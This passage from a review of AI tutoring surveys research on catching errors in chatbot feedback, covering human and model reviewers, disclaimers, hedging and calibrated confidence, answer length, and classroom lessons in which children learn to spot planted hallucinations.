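The Eedi platform logged every draft and what the tutor did with it, so the researchers could use these logs to check whether tutors approved more drafts as the weeks went by. For a stronger test, they could plant known errors in the drafts during a simulation and compare how many the supervisors caught in their first and third hours. Tutors would play the pupils so that no child was misled.

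### Staff review in a large course

In a university course, staff could review feedback after an exam instead of during a live chat. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* gives an idea of how much work that review would take. At the University of Munich, 70 students took a statistics mock exam with 38 exercises, and GPT-4 wrote feedback on their answers. Even with the instructors' solutions and scoring guidelines, it made errors in about 7% of its comments.

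This rate is about 50 times the one in the Eedi audit, but the two are not comparable. GPT-4 was an older model, and the Munich team counted anything that might mislead or confuse a first-term student. The team also searched more thoroughly, as the person who grades the real exam read all 2,389 comments. A colleague then checked the comments flagged as wrong, which led to five changes. Nobody reread the others, so the team may also have missed some errors.

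Students had already received the feedback by then, so the review protected none of them. Reviewing the comments beforehand, at 30 seconds each, would take about 20 hours for these 70 students, and 95 hours if all of the course's 300 or so students took the mock exam. Staff could save time on multiple-choice questions by approving one comment for each possible answer, but students would then get fixed hints, which helped less than a conversation in the Eedi trial.

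### A second model as reviewer

A model can read drafts much faster than a person. *DeanLLM* (Qian, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), first released as "Dean of LLM Tutors", proposes that a second model review each piece of feedback before a student sees it. The reviewer scores the feedback on 16 criteria, including whether it is clear, tells the student what to do next, and conflicts with the student's work, itself or known facts. If the score is too low, the system has the tutor model write new feedback, then picks the best version.

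To test how well models review AI feedback, Qian and colleagues had human experts rate feedback on invented computer science assignments modelled on real coursework. General-purpose models with ordinary prompts agreed with the experts only to a limited extent on content quality. The best reviewer, a version of GPT-4.1 trained on the experts' scores, matched the experts 79.8% of the time, with a kappa of 0.686. Reasoning models were especially good at detecting hallucinations.

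An accuracy of 79.8% means that about one judgement in five differed from the experts'. It does not measure the share of hallucinations the reviewer would stop, because a reviewer with high overall accuracy can still miss many rare errors, as Khan Academy's model judge did. Review by a second model can also make good feedback worse, as it sometimes did with the logic tutors.

Qian and colleagues also found that the human experts tended to judge feedback as a whole, while the model treated the 16 points more separately. This suggests using both. A human reviewer who likes the general tone of a message may overlook one wrong number, which a model that checks each detail could flag. The human could then decide whether the message suits the pupil.

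Eedi plans to reduce the human's part further, with a future system in which the AI runs independently and calls in a human moderator only when a conversation goes off track. That would remove most of the review work, but the moderator would see only what the system flags. A draft that gives the pupil's choice as "Certain" instead of "Impossible" looks like a normal part of a lesson, so the system might not flag it. For errors of this kind, a simpler check may work better than a moderator or a second model. If Eedi stores the answer options as text, a program could compare every option a draft mentions with the option in the question and hold the message back when they differ.

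## Warnings, stated uncertainty and shorter answers

Voting, answer keys, checking software and human review are meant to stop errors before the learner reads them. Another approach leaves the errors in place and is meant to change how the learner responds, through a warning, a hedge in the reply, a shorter reply or a lesson on how chatbots fail. These measures cost little, and some work with chatbots that the school does not control. Learners seem to need the help, since those in the statistics experiment had only about a 15% chance of reporting an error.

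To judge such a measure, researchers need to know how often learners reject wrong answers and how often they reject right ones. Suppose that after a warning, learners reject 50% of wrong answers instead of 30%, and 25% of right answers instead of 5%. They now catch more errors but also reject more right answers. The gap between the two rates is still 25 points, so they have become more suspicious without getting better at telling wrong answers from right ones.

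### A disclaimer in every reply

*Disclosures & Disclaimers* (Bo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) tested warnings on a GPT-4 tutor in a Canadian university database course in spring 2024. The 199 students first answered a difficult multiple-choice question alone, choosing as many of the five options as they thought right. They could then revise their answer with the tutor's help.

Before the chat, students in the experiment read either the tutor's full prompt, a summary of its goals and restrictions, or an unrelated text. For some students in each of these three groups, the tutor ended its replies with a disclaimer, such as a reminder to verify the information. This made six groups, with about 33 students in each if the groups were equal.

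The tutor handled this question badly. On average, students' marks fell by 0.10 out of 1 after they used it, while their confidence in their answer rose by 0.94 points on a seven-point scale. The researchers had not planned for the tutor to do badly, but it let them see which students followed bad advice.

| Average per student | Disclaimer | No disclaimer | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in mark | −0.05 | −0.14 | 0.06 |
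| Changes to the answer | 1.04 | 1.26 | 0.19 |
| Words per message to the tutor | 26.0 | 22.0 | 0.03 |

Students who saw the disclaimer lost fewer marks, but the difference was just short of statistical significance. With about 100 students in each group, the true benefit could plausibly be anywhere from nothing to 0.18 of a mark. Bo and colleagues write in their discussion that disclaimers improved performance, but these results are not strong enough to establish that.

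Reading about the tutor's goals did not reduce students' reliance on its bad advice. But students who read the full prompt gained less false confidence than those who read an unrelated text, and they more often put the question in their own words instead of pasting it in.

Even if the disclaimer's benefit is real, it may come from distrust alone. A student who ignores all the advice keeps a good mark when most of it is poor, but would lose out with a better tutor. The students' longer messages are more encouraging, because the students may have been adding their own reasoning or questioning the tutor's. The tutor wrote the disclaimers itself, so the instruction to mention its limitations may also have changed the rest of its replies.

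Bo and colleagues expect the effect of a disclaimer to wear off. Students in their study asked for other safeguards, such as citations to the course material or a percentage for the tutor's confidence in each answer. One student wanted a guarantee that any mistakes would be "on [LLM Tutor] and not on me".

### A warning about a tutor that made no mistakes

A warning that a tutor may be wrong can affect learners even when the tutor makes no errors. In *Warning About AI Fallibility Increases Help-Seeking in an Intelligent Tutoring System*, Nagashima, Hladký and Rief (2026) describe testing this in autumn 2025 with pupils aged 12 and 13 at a school in Tokyo. The pupils practised systems of linear equations with a rule-based tutor, in which a cartoon fox called Maddox gave prewritten hints that contained no errors.

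The researchers randomly chose twelve pupils in each of seven classes to see a message that Maddox could make mistakes and that they should think critically about his guidance. The other pupils saw a message asking them to read his guidance carefully. Each message appeared three times, and the tutor was otherwise identical, so any difference between the groups should come from the wording. After absences, 252 pupils remained.

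| Average per step | Warned of mistakes | Told to read carefully | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hints requested | 1.09 | 0.75 | 0.02 |
| Errors | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Time spent | 1.60 | 1.36 | 0.39 |

The warned pupils asked for 45% more hints but did not make significantly fewer errors. A simple correction for testing three outcomes would raise the p-value for hints to about 0.06, so the result needs repeating.

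The experiment does not show whether the warning helped pupils learn. Nagashima and colleagues tested pupils before the practice and planned to test them again afterwards, but class cancellations kept many from taking the second test, and the paper reports results from neither test. The experiment also did not measure trust.

Strangely, pupils who were warned about Maddox asked Maddox for more help. Nagashima and colleagues suggest that these pupils may have wanted more hints to clarify ones they doubted, or may have become less sure of their own work. They also acknowledge that more requests can be a sign of overusing help. Asking for more hints could backfire if the hints contained real errors. If 1% of hints were wrong, the warned pupils would see about 1.1 wrong hints per 100 steps, compared with 0.75 for the others. A warning that named something else to consult, such as the textbook,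 might work better.

### Shorter answers

A long, fluent reply is tiring to check. In their 2026 experiment, Li and colleagues, who had earlier planted errors in the statistics chatbot, tested a less wordy chatbot. Learners got better at detecting errors that involved a logical fallacy, but they did not use other resources more.

Both results make sense if brevity mainly helps people follow an argument. A reader needs only the reply to spot a conclusion that doesn't follow, and a shorter reply leaves less to check. But the false claim about 95% confidence intervals is already short, and a beginner has to open the textbook to catch it, which shorter answers did not encourage people to do.

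An answer can also be too short. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 24 working adults judge GPT-5's explanations of 15 critical-thinking problems. In seven of them, the researchers had changed the conclusion to a wrong one and left the reasoning intact. The explanations ran from 42 to 150 words, and the researchers divided them into three groups by length. The table gives their statistical model's estimates, restated as rejection rates.

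| Length | Wrong explanations rejected | Right explanations rejected | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 24.5% | 28.5% | −4.0 |
| Medium | 54.2% | 18.9% | 35.3 |
| Long | 30.7% | 20.5% | 10.2 |

People could not tell right short explanations from wrong ones, and rejected the right ones slightly more often. They did much better with medium-length explanations. However, the study had only two or three wrong explanations of each length, seven in total, so some of the difference may come from the particular problems. Even the "long" explanations would be quite short for a chatbot.

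These results don't necessarily conflict with those of Li and colleagues. If the tutor wrongly treats two draws from a bag as independent and says only that the chance of two red balls is 9/25, the student has no working to check. If it writes 3/5 × 3/5 = 9/25, the student can see that the second fraction ignores the ball already drawn, but might miss that line in a page of text about probability.

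Asking for brevity may also make the model less accurate. VOI's *Don't Ask For A Short Response To AI Chatbot*, an Indonesian news report, describes research by the AI testing company Giskard in which requests for concise answers increased hallucination. But *Verbosity ≠ Veracity* (2024) found that four older models were more uncertain when they gave longer answers. The uncertainty may have caused the length, so shortening the answers would not necessarily have made them more accurate. A reasoning model can avoid some of the trade-off by working at length before it writes a short reply, as long as the reply still includes the steps a student needs to check.

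### Doubt that never varies

Li and colleagues also tested a chatbot that expressed uncertainty in every answer. Learners adopted fewer of its wrong answers, but the effects on learning were mixed. The researchers conclude that the uncertainty signal needs to be more credible, and that learners need help to stay engaged when they stop using the chatbot.

A tutor that hedges every answer gives learners no way to decide which ones to check. Suppose two tutors each get 20 of 100 answers wrong. One hedges all 100, and the other hedges only when it is unsure, so its hedges give learners some idea of where the errors might be.

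| | Answers | Wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant doubt, hedged | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| Selective doubt, hedged | 25 | 15 | 60% |
| Selective doubt, not hedged | 75 | 5 | 7% |

A student with time to check 25 answers would find about 5 errors with the first tutor, by picking answers at random, and 15 with the second, by checking the hedged ones. In terms of probability, a hedge multiplies the odds that an answer is wrong by

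P(hedge, given a wrong answer) / P(hedge, given a right answer).

For the selective tutor, this ratio is 0.75/0.125 = 6, which raises the odds that an answer is wrong from 1 to 4 to 6 to 4. For the constant tutor, it is 1/1, so the odds stay the same. A learner who takes the constant hedges seriously can only trust every answer less, including the 80 right ones. That could produce the pattern Li and colleagues found, in which learners adopted fewer wrong answers but showed no clear gain in learning.

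Calibration alone does not solve this, because the stated confidence also has to vary with the chance of error. A tutor that says "I'm 80% sure" with every answer and is right 80% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but it expresses the same doubt about its right answers as its wrong ones.

If stated confidence does vary, people can learn to use it even when the numbers are too high or too low. In *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), 200 adults watched moving dots and saw an AI's claim about which colour was more common, along with its stated confidence. They then judged whether the claim was right. The colours had equal numbers of dots and the AI was right half the time, so only the stated confidence could help. After each of the 50 trials, participants learned whether they had judged correctly.

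| Stated confidence | Judgements correct, first 10 trials | Judgements correct, last 10 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Higher when wrong | 42% | 69% |

Participants learned to detect the overconfident AI's wrong claims rather than just distrusting it more. They accepted 62% of its wrong claims at first and 19% by the end, when they also accepted 92% of its right ones. Participants had more trouble when high confidence meant a wrong claim, and 44% of those in that condition never learned to do well.

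Li and Steyvers describe the learning with a formula. If *c* is the AI's stated confidence and *v* is how likely the person thinks it is to be right, then

log(*v*/(1 − *v*)) = *b* + *w* × log(*c*/(1 − *c*)).

Here *b* is the person's general trust in the AI and *w* is how much attention they pay to its confidence. After each answer, the person adjusts both according to how far *v* was from the truth. Someone who has learned that an AI is overconfident might have *w* = 1 and *b* = −1.1, and would then treat a stated 90% as about 75% and a stated 75% as about 50%. If the AI expresses the same doubt about every answer, *c* never changes, and *v* is the same for every answer at a given level of trust. Experience can then change how much the person trusts the AI overall, but it can't help them single out its errors.

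Judging dots is very different from learning algebra, and students seldom find out immediately whether a tutor's reply was right. A platform that marks each step by fixed rules could tell them, but they would then have less need for the tutor's stated confidence. Evidence on how learners respond when a tutor's stated uncertainty is well calibrated is hard to find.

Other work with adults suggests that showing them an AI's certainty as a number may change their confidence only slightly. In an experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, participants rated their confidence in their own decisions at about 5.9 out of 7 when the AI's certainty was high and 5.6 when it was low. The difference was statistically significant, but participants were still quite confident when the AI's certainty was low.

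A model can also state its uncertainty in words. UC Irvine (2025) describes an experiment that tied the wording of answers to the model's internal confidence, so that a low-confidence answer began "I am not sure the answer is A". In a worked solution, the hedge would need to appear next to the doubtful step. Even then, readers of a long response have to decide which uncertain parts matter for their task and what to do about them (*U-Lens*, 2026).

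The tutor could decline to answer, rather than hedge, when its confidence falls below a threshold, as in the scoring rule from Kalai and colleagues. If the selective tutor withheld its 25 hedged answers, the student would see 5 errors instead of 20 but lose 10 right answers. Wineburg and Ziv (2025) see a further benefit in their opinion piece for teachers, *AI Is Trained to Avoid These 3 Words*. They call "I don't know" essential to learning, and chatbots rarely model it for students.

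### Lessons in spotting errors

Schools can also teach pupils to expect errors, whichever chatbot they use. The Star's *Schools are starting to teach AI literacy* (August 2026) reported that for many schools, teaching AI literacy means helping children see chatbots' flaws.

*How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* describes workshops for 115 learners, in which the system secretly made some chatbots' replies wrong. The 39 older students, aged 10 to 18, rated their own awareness of hallucination before and after, on a scale that apparently runs from −2 to 2. The average rating rose from 0.81 to 1.35 among those aged 10 to 13 and from 1.04 to 1.65 among those aged 14 to 18.

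These are large gains in students' beliefs about themselves. One survey item was "I can identify when a chatbot provides a hallucinated (made-up) answer", and a student can start agreeing with that without getting better at spotting such answers. The workshops had no comparison group, and the paper doesn't report how often students caught the planted errors.

Knowing about hallucination also did not stop students from building confident-sounding chatbots. On a scale from 1 to 3, those aged 10 to 13 set their chatbots' confidence at 2.62 on average, compared with 2.29 for the older group. Some had good reasons. One student, who clearly understood that a confident tone is no evidence of accuracy, turned confidence "way up" for a chatbot designed to give wrong answers and chose a medium setting for a study chatbot so that it would accept corrections.

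Another student, whose chatbot kept hallucinating, added a rule to "always double-check information before telling it to the user". The errors decreased, and the model's displayed reasoning included the words "double check the information". But the system stopped planting errors when a student's instructions improved, so the rule may have worked only for that reason.

Xiao, Rajapaksha and colleagues (2026), in *If My Toy Could Talk*, give a fuller account of the youngest group, 76 children aged 7 to 9 who built chatbot versions of their own toys. For a lesson called "AI Mistake Detectives", the children read *The Very Hungry Caterpillar* and questioned their toys about it. The system changed details in some replies, so that three apples might become five. (In the book, the caterpillar eats one apple, so a child who checked would have found both numbers wrong.)

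The lesson encouraged children to look in the book, repeat the question, notice how confident the toy sounded and ask it to explain. Looking in the book is by far the best of these habits, because repeating a question misses the same errors as voting does, and a wrong answer can come with a confident tone and a convincing explanation. When a toy behaved unexpectedly, the children typically corrected it, persisted or tested it again, but Xiao and colleagues did not measure how many of the planted errors the children found.

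The game AI Puzzlers deals with explanations more directly. Children solve visual pattern puzzles, watch an AI system try them and press a button to have it explain its attempt. According to the University of Washington's *This puzzle game shows kids how they're smarter than AI* (2025), the explanation is often inaccurate even when the solution is right. More than 100 children in grades 3 to 8 tried the game at a university open day. The game gives children a good reason to judge an answer and its explanation separately, which few warnings do. But newer models fail at fewer simple puzzles, so teachers will need to keep finding new examples, or pupils may conclude that the problem has gone away.

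Another idea is to tell students how badly their classmates did at spotting errors, but the evidence for it is poor. For *Student Attitudes and Skills in a World of AI Hallucinations*, Dang and Nguyen (2025) told some economics students that only 20% of their year had spotted ChatGPT's errors in a piece of coursework. They write that this made the students less confident and more worried, but their table shows the opposite. Only 43 students responded, and the survey measured attitudes, not whether anyone got better at finding errors.

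A lesson that only lowers students' trust in AI may not change how they use it. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), eight students had little trust in AI but relied on it heavily because it was easy to reach and anonymous. They trusted human experts more but asked them for help less often, partly because they feared being judged.

It may matter more whether pupils learn why a chatbot fails. *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* cites a 2003 study by Dzindolet and colleagues in which people quickly lost trust in an automated aid after seeing it make mistakes, but trusted and relied on it more when they knew why the mistakes happened. Greater reliance could be harmful if the explanation only reassures pupils. But a pupil who learns that a chatbot often misreads diagrams has reason to check its reading of a graph, and no new reason to doubt its definition of a prime number.
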